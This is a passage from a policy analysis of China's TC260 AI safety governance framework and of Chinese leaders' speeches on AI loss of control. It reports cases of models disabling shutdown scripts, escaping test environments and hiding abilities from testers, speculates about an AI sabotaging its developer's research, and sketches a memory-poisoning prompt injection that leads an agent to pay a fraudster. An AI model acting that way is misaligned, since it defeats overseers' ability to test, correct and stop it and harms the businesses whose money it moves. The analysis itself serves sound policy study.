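| Spread of open-weight models | Flaws pass to "downstream models" | **2.0:** criminals can more easily train "malicious models". **3.0:** users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot update every copy |
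| Risk grading | "Classify and grade AI systems" | **2.0:** five levels and three factors. **3.0:** countermeasures should match the grade |
| Safety assessment | "Regularly conduct safety and security evaluation tests" | **2.0:** "establishing an AI safety assessment system". **3.0:** a warning that models may hide their "real abilities" |
| Emergency shut-off | "Emergency management and control measures" in key sectors | **2.0:** "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". **3.0:** reports of models disabling shutdown scripts |
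| Human final decision | Users keep AI "subject to human control" | **2.0:** people keep "final decision-making authority" at critical stages. **3.0:** AI "always" under human control |

Most of these elements were already there in 2024, at least in outline. The clearest newcomer is recursive self-improvement.

### Self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement is when AI helps build better AI, which then helps build something better still. It differs from the self-copying in version 1.0, since a copy is no more capable than the original. TC260 came closer to the idea in version 2.0, where, in Jiang's translation, it warned of "beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" that could lead to AI competing with humanity for control. But it presented these leaps as a future possibility.

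In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column in The Korea Times, summarizes the preface as saying that AI "may show a self-accelerating trend", but the Chinese phrase, *yi xianxian chu*, means that the trend has already appeared.

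This is a bold statement for a committee that drafts by consensus with companies. But it appears in the preface, where TC260 doesn't have to attach a countermeasure. A company could pay attention to self-improving AI without measuring how much of its research is done by AI or telling a regulator when that share rises. "Attention and vigilance" would be more useful if TC260 said what to watch for.

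The rest of the preface mostly covers more familiar progress. TC260 describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and lists advances in long-term planning, memory and complex reasoning. The preface to version 2.0 gave different reasons for revising the framework, which according to Jiang were the faster-than-expected arrival of powerful reasoning models and of small, efficient open-source models. So TC260 has updated its account of the danger each year in response to companies' recent releases, which is sensible but leaves it somewhat behind them.

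### Weapons of mass destruction

In version 1.0, TC260 listed help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under "dual-use items and technologies", which have both civilian and military uses. Its countermeasures were to remove features that people might abuse and to trace what customers end up using an AI system for. Tracing may work for a company that sells access to its model and knows its customers, but it is almost useless once strangers have downloaded the weights.

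Version 1.0 also contains a third measure, to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. The table at the back pairs it with bad training data and data leaks, but omits it from the row on dual-use technologies. Sheehan and Singer cite the same measure as one of the answers to weapons risks in version 2.0. The measure therefore predates version 2.0, and in 2025 TC260 mainly added a better explanation of the danger.

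TC260 said that models learn from broad collections of text that can include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, searching outside documents and using what they find in their answers. TC260 warned that extremists or terrorists could use such systems to learn how to design, make and use these weapons, which would undermine existing international controls. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge during training.

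The remedy is incomplete on this explanation, because removing documents from the training data does not stop the system from looking them up later. It is also hard to decide what to remove, because a vaccine researcher needs much of the same biology as someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous. Filtering out the most specific instructions is still worthwhile, especially for open-weight models, whose users can switch off any filter on the answers. But it needs to be combined with tests of what the finished model can help someone do.

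Version 3.0 approaches the subject more broadly in the paragraph that introduces its principles, where TC260 says China should actively research common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The term could cover both weapons and runaway AI, though the paragraph names neither. The equivalent paragraph in version 1.0 had no such line, but it did have one on safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests, which is no longer there. In principle 1.1 of version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 also lists risks to human survival and development.

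### Cyberattacks, with and without an attacker

Cyberattacks are the frontier risk that TC260, a cybersecurity committee, should know best, but its first countermeasure did not match the risk. Version 1.0 warns that AI can find vulnerabilities, crack passwords and write malicious code. The table at the back pairs this with a mechanism to prevent others from interfering or tampering with the model. That would protect an AI system from hackers, but the risk is that hackers will use AI to attack others. A separate entry on cyber weapons has more suitable countermeasures, namely the limits on features and the tracing of end use.

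By version 3.0, the threat to cybersecurity has its own heading among the application risks, with three entries. One is that attack skills will spread, because people can give AI instructions in plain language and may even build autonomous cyber weapons. Another is that defenders will fall behind, because many existing defenses compare activity with fixed rules and known attack patterns, while an AI attacker can keep changing its methods. The third is that AI is developing unevenly, which could upset the balance of cyber capabilities. TC260 doesn't say between whom, but a Chinese reader would probably think of the United States.

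The remaining entry, the most interesting for frontier risk, concerns an agent that has a legitimate task but breaks the rules to complete it, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack alone. In severe cases, TC260 writes, this could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. According to a box on the subject, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

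This scenario is a loss of control as well as a cyberattack, because no malicious user is involved. Cases like this may make loss of control a practical concern for Chinese regulators, even if they don't believe AI will become self-aware. They already have laws, staff and emergency plans for network intrusions, and an intrusion that no person ordered still counts as one.

This approach could miss an AI that gains influence by persuading people, or by deliberately making small errors in its developer's research, because such an AI might never break into anything.

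### Open-weight models

TC260 sees open source as a solution as well as a risk, which complicates its treatment of open-weight models. In version 1.0, it complained that certain countries were using export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. Part of its response was to make AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms. In the same version, TC260 warned that flaws in a foundation model pass to models built on it, but the countermeasures it listed were about protecting systems from tampering and keeping personal data out of their answers. Neither would do much about a flaw that a company has inherited from someone else's model.

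In version 2.0, TC260 discussed the danger more openly. It warned about inherited flaws and said that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They also found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only called for better assessing how flaws spread from one model to another. That might help a company that picks up a defective model by accident, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who wants a malicious model.

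Version 3.0 describes the problem more precisely. TC260 writes that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. The same entry criticizes closed models because their developers alone design the safety rules, which outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust. These criticisms are reasonable, but they also suit China's interests, since its leading companies publish their models' weights.

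Defenders benefit from open weights too. According to a caption in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and use them for defense. Policymakers have to weigh this against the help the same models give attackers. The balance may well differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a defender can use a model to find and repair a software flaw in an afternoon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

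The measures in version 3.0 seem stricter. In an interview on CCTV News (央视新闻), the presenter said that the new version strengthens the management of the open-source ecosystem and specifies prohibited acts in downloading and using open models. A clear list of prohibitions is useful to a bank or hospital that wants to follow the rules, but it is a weak defense against a terrorist, who already has the weights and is willing to break a non-binding framework.

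### How the grading works

TC260 began with the idea of grading AI systems and moved on to grading risks. In version 2.0 it listed five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the level:

- **Level of intelligence:** how capable the AI is.
- **Nature of application:** what people use it for.
- **Scale:** how widely they use it.

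By this logic, a model that writes menus for one restaurant would get a low grade. The same model would get a higher grade if it advised thousands of doctors, and a very capable model controlling a national power grid would presumably be near the top. Grading is meant to match the precautions to the danger, so that the restaurant's model doesn't have to meet the standards set for the power grid's. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and has an appendix on grading principles.

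This scheme is sensible for most uses of AI, because TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt it, and a medical regulator knows much better than a cybersecurity committee what harm a wrong diagnosis can do. Sheehan and Singer still found the 2.0 version rather high-level and bureaucratic. It also fits frontier risk less well than it fits medicine or banking.

A new model still in testing has no customers or sector, so it would score low on scale, and it might not have an application yet. But Version 3.0 reports that models have broken into outside systems during tests. A high intelligence score could offset the low scale score, but only if whoever applies the scheme lets one factor outweigh the other two. If a model's weights are open, even its developer may not know who is using it or for what. A general-purpose model that could help with a biological weapon doesn't fall under the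 bank regulator or the transport ministry, so it isn't clear who would grade it.

### Who would do the testing?

Accurate grades depend on good information. In version 1.0, TC260 asked developers to define the aims and scope of their tests, use varied data and write detailed reports. Version 2.0 called for an AI safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer found this call particularly notable because they think China is betting that standards and evaluations can limit frontier risks without burdensome new regulation. They also judged in October 2025 that China was behind the United States in evaluating these risks.

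Officials who presented version 3.0 described several layers of checks. Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped draft it, told CCTV News that companies would assess themselves, third parties would check the results, and regulators would review them and carry out spot checks. The tests would change as the technology did. This is a good design because companies have an obvious incentive to rate their own models favorably.

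Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support center, acknowledged that China still needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. If testers don't yet check guardrails regularly, it will be some time before they can reliably tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability. That job looks even harder given the examples in Version 3.0, which include models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

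### Agents

Agents are the main new subject of version 3.0. TC260 sorts their risks into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions:** an attacker steals an agent's credentials, or the owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent misunderstands its instructions, or someone hijacks its goal.
- **Tools:** a plug-in or outside service feeds the agent false data or malicious instructions.
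- **Memory:** the agent stores something false or sensitive, which later leads to bad decisions or a leak.

A single agent can run into all four. For example, a company might let an agent read its email and pay its bills. A fraudster sends a message with hidden instructions, and the agent saves them in its memory as a new company rule. The next day, it uses its access to the bank account to pay the fraudster. The agent treats every step as routine, and employees may not notice until the money is gone.

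The new appendix, called "Agentic AI risk management framework" in the official English, fills nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on grading and two for the one on trustworthy AI. TC260 evidently expects agents to be a large part of its work.

Much of this is ordinary computer security, and the fraud above would not count as a frontier risk. But the same precautions can help with more serious cases. An agent with narrow permissions has fewer ways to do damage, whether a thief has hijacked it or it has started to pursue a goal nobody gave it. People can also support logs and access limits without agreeing on how likely an AI takeover is, so a committee that includes companies is more likely to approve them.

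Version 3.0 also separately lists the risks of robots and other AI with a physical body. One entry describes a single machine that goes out of control and sets off a chain of accidents across a warehouse, a road network or a swarm of drones. This is another looser use of "loss of control", because the machine is malfunctioning and nothing in the entry suggests that it is resisting its operators.

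Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar in the 央视新闻 interview, sees a structural change. He said that in earlier decades people carried their real-world behavior into cyberspace and regulators followed them there, but now what agents do in cyberspace affects the physical world. He also described releasing three versions in three years as governance in "small, quick steps". That pace has helped TC260 keep up with agents, but a new version every September may be a burden for companies that have just adapted to the last one.

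### How much has changed?

The Chinese experts who have written about version 2.0 see a large change. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered its discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. In Sheehan and Singer's translation, he said it brought "existential risks" into "policy considerations", including AI help with weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behavior. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab went further, in Jiang's account, calling the update a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to making sure that the technology stays under human control.

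Both men wrote commentaries to explain the framework, and Wang's appeared on the CAC's own website, which was unlikely to publish a critical review. The commentaries are better evidence of how the regulator wants people to read the framework than of how well it works. They are still useful because the CAC chose to publish an essay about humanity's long-term survival when it could have promoted version 2.0 as a way to catch deepfakes and protect personal data.

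Sheehan and Singer, of an American think tank, agree that version 2.0 covers catastrophic risks in more depth than version 1.0, but they don't expect these risks to replace political content as the Party's first concern. They also think China still puts development ahead of safety, in practice as well as in words. The framework supports their point about development. In version 3.0, as in version 1.0, TC260 makes AI innovation the first priority and treats preventing risks as the starting point and the goal.

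Version 3.0 is too recent to have attracted as much analysis as version 2.0. The experts who analyzed version 2.0 are probably each right about different parts of the framework. The description of frontier risk has improved a lot in two years. In 2024 it consisted of a few lines about self-aware machines and weapons, and by 2026 it included specific failures that researchers had observed in real models. The recommendations for developers have changed more slowly, at least between versions 1.0 and 2.0. For malicious open models, version 2.0 recommended more assessment, and for weapons knowledge, it recommended a data filter carried over from version 1.0.

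### When should a developer stop?

The most useful thing a framework could include for a frontier developer is a rule on when to stop. For example, it could require a company to withhold a model or pause its training if tests show that the model can guide a non-expert through making a pathogen. Version 1.0 contains no such rule. It mentions a threshold for systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain level, but TC260 didn't give a number. A system that crosses the threshold would have to be registered and properly protected throughout its life, but its developer would not have to pause training or withhold the model.

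The risk grades in version 2.0 don't specify which test results would make a risk "extremely serious" or what a developer would then have to do. The circuit breakers are closer to a stopping rule, but they apply to systems that are already running. Principle 1.1 of version 3.0 promises timely measures against risks to human survival but doesn't define either the risks or the measures. DeepSeek's own policy is more definite, since it at least rules out some releases.

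TC260 may have good reasons for avoiding a fixed threshold. Tests of dangerous abilities are still unreliable, and a threshold set in 2024 would probably look outdated by now. The companies that help write the framework would also find it hard to agree on a rule that could halt their best models. But that difficulty also makes the companies unlikely to settle the matter among themselves, and the tests will stay unreliable unless someone pays for better ones.

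Version 3.0 suggests that TC260 knows the work is unfinished. It calls for research on norms for catastrophic risks, which implies that China doesn't yet have such norms. Principle 1.5, on preventing loss of control, calls for international consensus on governance, so TC260 evidently doesn't think China can deal with the problem alone.

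## What have Chinese leaders said about AI risk, at home and abroad?

The committee TC260 has issued detailed warnings, but it ranks far below China's leaders. Xi Jinping usually gives AI risk only a sentence or two when he talks about it, but ministries quote those sentences in their own documents and companies search them for hints of new rules. Much of the wording is recycled, so a reader has to compare a speech with earlier ones to find what is new, and check whether the authorities published the whole text or only a summary.

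### Davos and the Politburo, early 2025

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group, warned about AI risk when he took a question at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. The official summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), reports that he compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" without trusting the brake. He said that if countries fell into "disorderly competition", the result would be a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role in making rules, and pointed to its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity.

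Ding cited nuclear and biological dangers as examples of successful governance. In the summary, he doesn't say that AI could help someone build nuclear or biological weapons, though TC260 had written this four months earlier. The danger he described was a race between countries, and he said China would not "engage in excessive international competition". He also said that China had already "put in place robust regulatory systems, institutions and measures", which fairly described its rules for public chatbots but somewhat overstated those for frontier models.

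Three months later, on 25 April 2025, Xi spoke at a Politburo study session on AI. These sessions start with a briefing by an outside expert, after which Xi gives instructions. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, provides the state news agency's summary in Chinese and English. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented development opportunities, but also unprecedented risks and challenges." He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical standards, and to build "a technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response system" so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable.

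Xi was much keener on competition than Ding had been in Davos. He wanted China to "take the lead and gain an advantage" in AI, and to master high-end chips and basic software. They didn't strictly contradict each other, because a country can try to lead in AI while complaining that the competition is disorderly. But a foreign listener who had heard only Ding would have had a poor idea of China's priorities.

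In the April summary, Xi used "controllable" to mean both that people can control AI and that China can make chips and software without depending on foreigners.

Specialists disagreed about how much was new. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, published a *Forum* on the April session. In it, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that China's leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They traced "safe, reliable, and controllable" to a 2018 Politburo session. They found that the phrase about monitoring, warning and emergency response was new, although ethics guidelines from 2021 and the national emergency plan had described similar mechanisms. They also pointed out that Xi named no concrete risk.

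Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how closely the summary followed older messaging. It didn't mention large language models, agents or superintelligence. She also noted that the invited expert, Zheng Nanning, was an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, which suggested the Politburo had no special interest in the newest systems.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Zheng warned at WAIC in July 2025 that AI was showing a capacity for self-improvement. He said that once AI took charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control." It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing that April. His warning closely resembles the passage on self-accelerating AI in the preface to version 3.0 of the framework, written more than a year after the WAIC speech. TC260 may have taken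 the idea from Zheng, or both may have taken it from a wider discussion among Chinese experts.

### Summaries and full texts

Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking leader, opened WAIC on 26 July 2025. In the official summary of his speech, translated by Geopolitechs (2025), he says of AI that "regardless of how technology evolves, it should be harnessed and controlled by humanity". Li acknowledged that AI's risks had drawn widespread attention and called for a balance between development and safety. He also said China was willing to offer the world more "Chinese solutions and wisdom", and proposed WAICO.

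Concordia AI staff who were in the hall found the summary very similar to Li's 2024 WAIC speech, with little new about China's position on safety. But they reported that Li discussed some of these topics in more depth in his full remarks, which the authorities never published. Delegates in Shanghai therefore heard more from him than the foreign governments that had to rely on the summary.

In November 2025 Xi promoted WAICO at the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies in South Korea. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on WAIC 2026 that Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI came at that conference in July 2026. He therefore probably did not warn the other leaders at the APEC summit about this risk.

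On 30 January 2026, the Politburo held a study session on future industries, such as quantum technology, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and robots. In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi told officials to explore effective ways to regulate these industries and "guard against related risks". The summary is misleading because a reader could reasonably conclude from it that he had nothing specific in mind.

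Months later the Party journal Qiushi published the full Chinese text of the speech, Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), in its eleventh issue of the year. Xi's fifth and last point repeats the April 2025 formula on monitoring, warning and emergency response. He then lists technology slipping out of control (*jishu shikong*), ethical lapses and the misuse of data as "new types of risk" that officials should prepare for. The summary had shortened all this to "related risks".

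Xi was talking about new technologies in general, and others, such as fusion reactors and gene-edited microbes, can also get out of control. Still, the expert who briefed the Politburo that day was Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, a government research institute. According to Concordia AI, Yu had warned at WAIC the previous July that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The briefers at both sessions had therefore spoken publicly about frontier risks by the summer of 2025. This is only circumstantial evidence about what China's leaders know, but it makes it less likely that nobody has raised the subject with them.

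On 24 June 2026, Li Qiang repeated most of Xi's January warning to an international audience at "Summer Davos", the World Economic Forum's meeting in the Chinese city of Dalian. According to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*, he said the world could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", and that there could be "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace. The two risks he named are the first two on the list Xi gave at a closed Politburo session, in the same order. Li left out only the misuse of data.

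Chinese diplomats had used stronger language before. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, quotes a July 2023 speech to the Security Council by China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun. He warned of AI becoming "a runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments." An ambassador's speech carries much less authority than Xi's, but Zhang spoke of a stop button two years before TC260 wrote about "one-click control", so this warning did not start at home.

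### Two speeches in nine days

Xi spoke about AI risk twice in July 2026, to very different audiences. On 8 July he addressed about 4,300 people, mostly Chinese scientists and officials, at a national science and technology conference in Beijing. Hubei Daily (2026), a provincial newspaper, printed the full text. The last of his six points was about ethics and safety. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were increasingly showing their "double-edged sword" effect. He asked for clear ethical standards, better risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and stronger protection for key facilities. He did not mention loss of control.

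Xi ended the same paragraph of the speech by telling the audience to take a deep part in global technology governance, to publicize "Chinese positions and Chinese solutions" widely, and to increase China's voice and influence in making international rules. He was unusually direct in presenting the promotion of China's approach abroad as partly a way to gain influence, and he gave that task to the same people he had just asked to manage the risks. A news summary in the newspaper includes the line about publicizing Chinese solutions but leaves out the aim of greater influence, presumably to save space, since the full speech is printed next to it.

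Nine days later Xi publicized those solutions himself, in his first appearance at WAIC. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) gives the official Chinese and English texts side by side. Risk was the second of his four points, after innovation and ahead of culture and global governance. He had put it last in January and on 8 July. China's assessment of the danger can't have changed much in nine days, so the higher position probably has more to do with the audience and the subject. A speech at a conference on global AI governance calls for more about AI risk than one about the whole of Chinese science.

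### What did Xi tell the world about risk?

| Wording in the July 2026 speech | Earlier match | Framework 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Inherent and secondary risks" | Two of the three risk classes in framework 2.0 | Still two of the three classes |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | April 2025 session, almost word for word | Copied into principle 1.5 |
| AI "always under human control" | Close to the stated aim of framework 2.0 | Copied into principle 1.5 |
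| Measures to "forestall loss of control" | A principle of framework 2.0 | In the title of principle 1.5 |
| A "consensus-based global governance framework" | April 2025 session, with "standards" added | Copied into principle 1.4 |
| Four questions "posed by our times" | None in the April 2025 session | Cited in the preface |
| Opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" | None in the April 2025 session | Missing from the principles |

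"Inherent and secondary risks" are two of the risk classes in TC260's framework, which lists many specific risks under them. The secondary class seems to date from version 2.0, so the speechwriters were probably using vocabulary less than a year old. Xi did not mention the class between these two, application risks, though he covered some of it by calling on countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use". Most foreign listeners would not have known that the terms came from the framework, where a Chinese regulator could look up what each one covered.

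The similarity doesn't prove that Xi's speechwriters worked from TC260's text, because they may have consulted the CAC or used terms already common among Chinese officials.

The links with April 2025 are easier to establish because whole clauses match, and they are the clearest example of a Chinese leader turning a domestic instruction into international advice. In April, Xi ordered Chinese officials to build a system for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In Shanghai, he recommended the same system to every country, adding laws and regulations at the start of the list.

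He also reused the April wording to describe China's own record. In April he had told officials to "hasten to formulate and improve" laws, policies, application norms and ethical standards. In July he told foreign guests that China was "continuously improving" the same four things, listed in identical Chinese. An order to finish incomplete work had become a description of work already under way. China had passed some rules in the meantime, so the claim had some basis, but it left out the urgency, which might have been the most useful thing for another government to hear.

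Xi said that AI must "always" remain under human control, going further than he had in April. That wording is clearer than "controllable" and close to how a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, quoted by China Daily, had explained the purpose of version 2.0.

The phrase "loss of control" comes near the end of the speech, outside the point on risk. In the official English, Xi says that with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." The Chinese sentence links the two more closely: the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve those measures. The principle is sensible, and demanding for a country whose models improve every few months. Annual updates to a voluntary framework might be too slow to meet it.

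Xi didn't say which measures he meant or what would count as losing control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI in Chinese writing. It describes one sense in which a thing stops working according to the rules or people's wishes, and a second in which people lose the ability to steer and manage it. A chatbot that starts producing nonsense is out of control only in the first sense, because its operator can still switch it off. Xi's demand that humans always stay in control fits the second sense better, and so does the first of his four questions.

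One of Xi's questions was how humans should live with machines that think. The others were about safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide between countries is growing. The official English is noticeably flatter than the Chinese. It words the first of these questions as "How to get along with thinking machines?", while the newsletter Sinocism's version of Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) has "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?"

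The official translators also wrote "security" for *anquan* in the question about algorithms, where Sinocism has "safety". They used "secure and controllable" and "the line of security" in the point on risk, but "safety and security" later, where Xi praises China's own efforts. Someone reading only the English could easily think his advice to other countries is mainly about cybersecurity.

Right after calling for human control, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others." He named no country, but the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips on national security grounds, and most of the audience would have understood the reference. The objection has some merit, since a government can call almost any commercial advantage a security matter. But Xi didn't say how to tell an excessive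 restriction from a reasonable one. Refusing to export a model because it could help with a cyberattack is also a national security restriction.

Xi named no specific hazards in the speech, such as biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or AI that improves itself. He encouraged open source without repeating any of TC260's warnings about criminals and removable safeguards. A detailed list of risks would have been out of place in a head of state's speech to a large conference, especially one launching WAICO, but foreign officials could not have learned from the speech what to test for.

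### Back into the framework

TC260 borrowed heavily from the speech for version 3.0 of the framework, which came out two months later. The preface opens with Xi's description of an "unprecedented period of active innovation", nearly word for word. TC260 says it wrote the new version partly to find the correct answers to the four "questions of the times". The framework's guiding principle, about strengthening risk awareness and making AI safe and controllable, is the heading of Xi's point on risk.

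The principles also copy Xi's wording. Principle 1.5 repeats his call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response word for word, followed by his phrases about abuse and human control. Principle 1.4 contains his sentence about coordinating strategies, rules and standards to form a global governance framework. In April 2025 Xi had asked for a global framework "and standards". He dropped "and standards" in his July speech in Shanghai, and TC260 leaves it out too, so the committee was clearly working from the July speech rather than the April text.

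Chinese official documents routinely quote Xi, so a copied sentence doesn't by itself show that anyone changed their mind about AI. TC260's additions are more informative. Xi had not defined loss of control, but in principle 1.5 the committee preceded his words with the example of agents slipping out of control, which engineers can recognize and test for. Xi may have meant something broader, but the regulator's experts chose to apply his words this way.

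Borrowing Xi's words probably helps TC260. A company will find it more awkward to dismiss the committee's worries about models that deceive their testers when those worries appear under a principle in his words. But the worries probably didn't come from Xi's speech, since TC260 took its examples from industry reports.

TC260 doesn't answer the four questions one by one. Its usual pairing of risks with countermeasures suits the question about safety when algorithms take part in decisions. It works poorly for the question of how humans should live with thinking machines, which no standards committee is likely to settle. The committee also leaves Xi's objection to overstretching national security out of its principles and repeats its older complaint about export controls instead.

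### What did he mean by it?

MIRI presents Xi's speech as a warning "that AI could escape human control" and as evidence that China wants to coordinate. This reading is plausible but goes further than the speech, in which Xi called for measures against loss of control without saying how likely he thought it was. MIRI's longest quotation from the speech also stops one sentence before his objection to overstretching national security, so its readers don't learn that his call for caution came with a complaint.

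Arcesati is more careful. She thinks Xi's explicit reference to loss of control is new and probably means AI systems misbehaving, but neither the speech nor other signals convince her that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. The best hint she finds that they do is the phrase "inherent and secondary risks", because inherent risks include flaws in a model's design. She also points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, which treats human control as preserving people's judgment and power in general. On that view, a society that lets machines make all its decisions has lost control even if the machines work perfectly.

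The examples in version 3.0 have since made it more likely that at least the experts who advise the regulator intend the narrower meaning. But the examples can't show what Xi himself believes, and Arcesati's doubt about the leadership remains reasonable.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end of a speech or mention it in passing. She sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in both of Xi's July speeches and links its timing to the progress of Chinese models. Officials could treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem when China's lagged, but now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, China needs to show foreign governments and customers that it takes their concerns seriously. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

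The order of Xi's points gives Lu some support, since safety moved up when he spoke to foreigners, as one would expect if he wanted to reassure them. But safety still came last in the speech of 8 July, so the shift at home looks smaller than she suggests. The January session is also hard to explain as an attempt to improve China's image. If Qiushi printed what Xi actually said, he warned the Politburo in a closed meeting about technology slipping out of control, and the first public summary left out the warning. A government that wanted to impress foreigners would have included it. More likely, Xi was concerned himself or had picked up the concern from advisers, and officials later found that expressing it was also useful abroad.

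Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, reads Xi's speech as a sign that regulation will tighten, most likely through more testing before release and "stricter rules on what Chinese AI providers can release." She also thinks Xi showed that China isn't ready to give up open source, because the popularity of its open models gives it a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Regulators could tighten the rules and still support open source if they held back only the most dangerous models, but they would have to decide which ones those are.

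The precedent for Schaefer's forecast isn't very encouraging. After the April 2025 session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's directives signaled "imminent regulatory action". Wagner and Zhou were less sure, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. Xi's words did reach official documents, and China made new AI rules over the next 15 months, but none of those rules required developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

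The draft list of export controls from October 2026 is the closest China has come so far to Schaefer's stricter release rules. The commerce ministry said it aimed to keep AI under human control, echoing Xi's call in Shanghai three months earlier. But the ministry also cited security, and governments that want Chinese models may well ask whether this overstretches the concept of security.

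## How is the framework presented abroad, and has any government adopted it?

A foreign official who wants to know what Chinese regulators fear would learn more from the framework than from Xi's warnings about AI, which are short and general. Sheehan and Singer note that versions 1.0 and 2.0 came out with official English translations, and TC260 published version 3.0 in Chinese and English in a single document. The English text starts on page 49 and runs for more than 80 pages, with the principle on "preventing loss of control" on its fifth page.

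The translation includes all of TC260's warnings, but it could be more polished. It uses two names for secondary risks, and a heading in version 3.0 on measures for AI safety management misspells the last word as "managment". These slips suggest that nobody edited the text for foreign regulators.

Many foreigners will see only a summary of the framework, and summaries often leave out the frontier risks. SESEC, the European project on Chinese standards, gave illegal activities, fake news and "information cocoons" as its examples of application risks in version 1.0. Those examples leave out TC260's concerns about biological weapons and AI seizing control. English-language coverage can also change the framework's title. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) called version 1.0 a "security" framework, although TC260 had chosen "safety".

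### The link to Xi's initiative

TC260, a cybersecurity committee, linked version 1.0 of the framework to Xi's diplomacy by presenting it as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. Foreign governments can learn from this claim that the framework exists and has high-level backing, but they learn nothing about frontier risk.

When Chinese officials list what China has done for global AI governance, they tend to name the Initiative and leave out the framework. In June 2026, for example, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, quoted by China Daily, cited the Initiative, the annual WAIC conference and the proposal for WAICO.

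TC260, too, now links the framework less closely to the Initiative. The Chinese preface to version 3.0 doesn't mention the Initiative and attributes the new version to technological progress and Xi's four questions. In its launch notice, 新华网 still says versions 1.0 and 2.0 carried out the Initiative, but describes version 3.0 as a response to new trends and challenges.

Version 3.0 still contains some diplomatic language. Its principles begin with a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of security, a core idea of Xi's Global Security Initiative according to China's 2025 white paper on national security (bilingual edition, Foreign Languages Press, 2025). Chinese committees often borrow such phrases, so this is only slight evidence that TC260 was writing for foreign readers.

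### The "China solution"

Chinese state media have told foreign readers more about frontier risk than Chinese diplomats have. In China Daily, a state newspaper aimed at foreigners, Jiang quoted long passages from version 2.0 of the framework about terrorists using AI to make weapons and AI competing with humanity for control.

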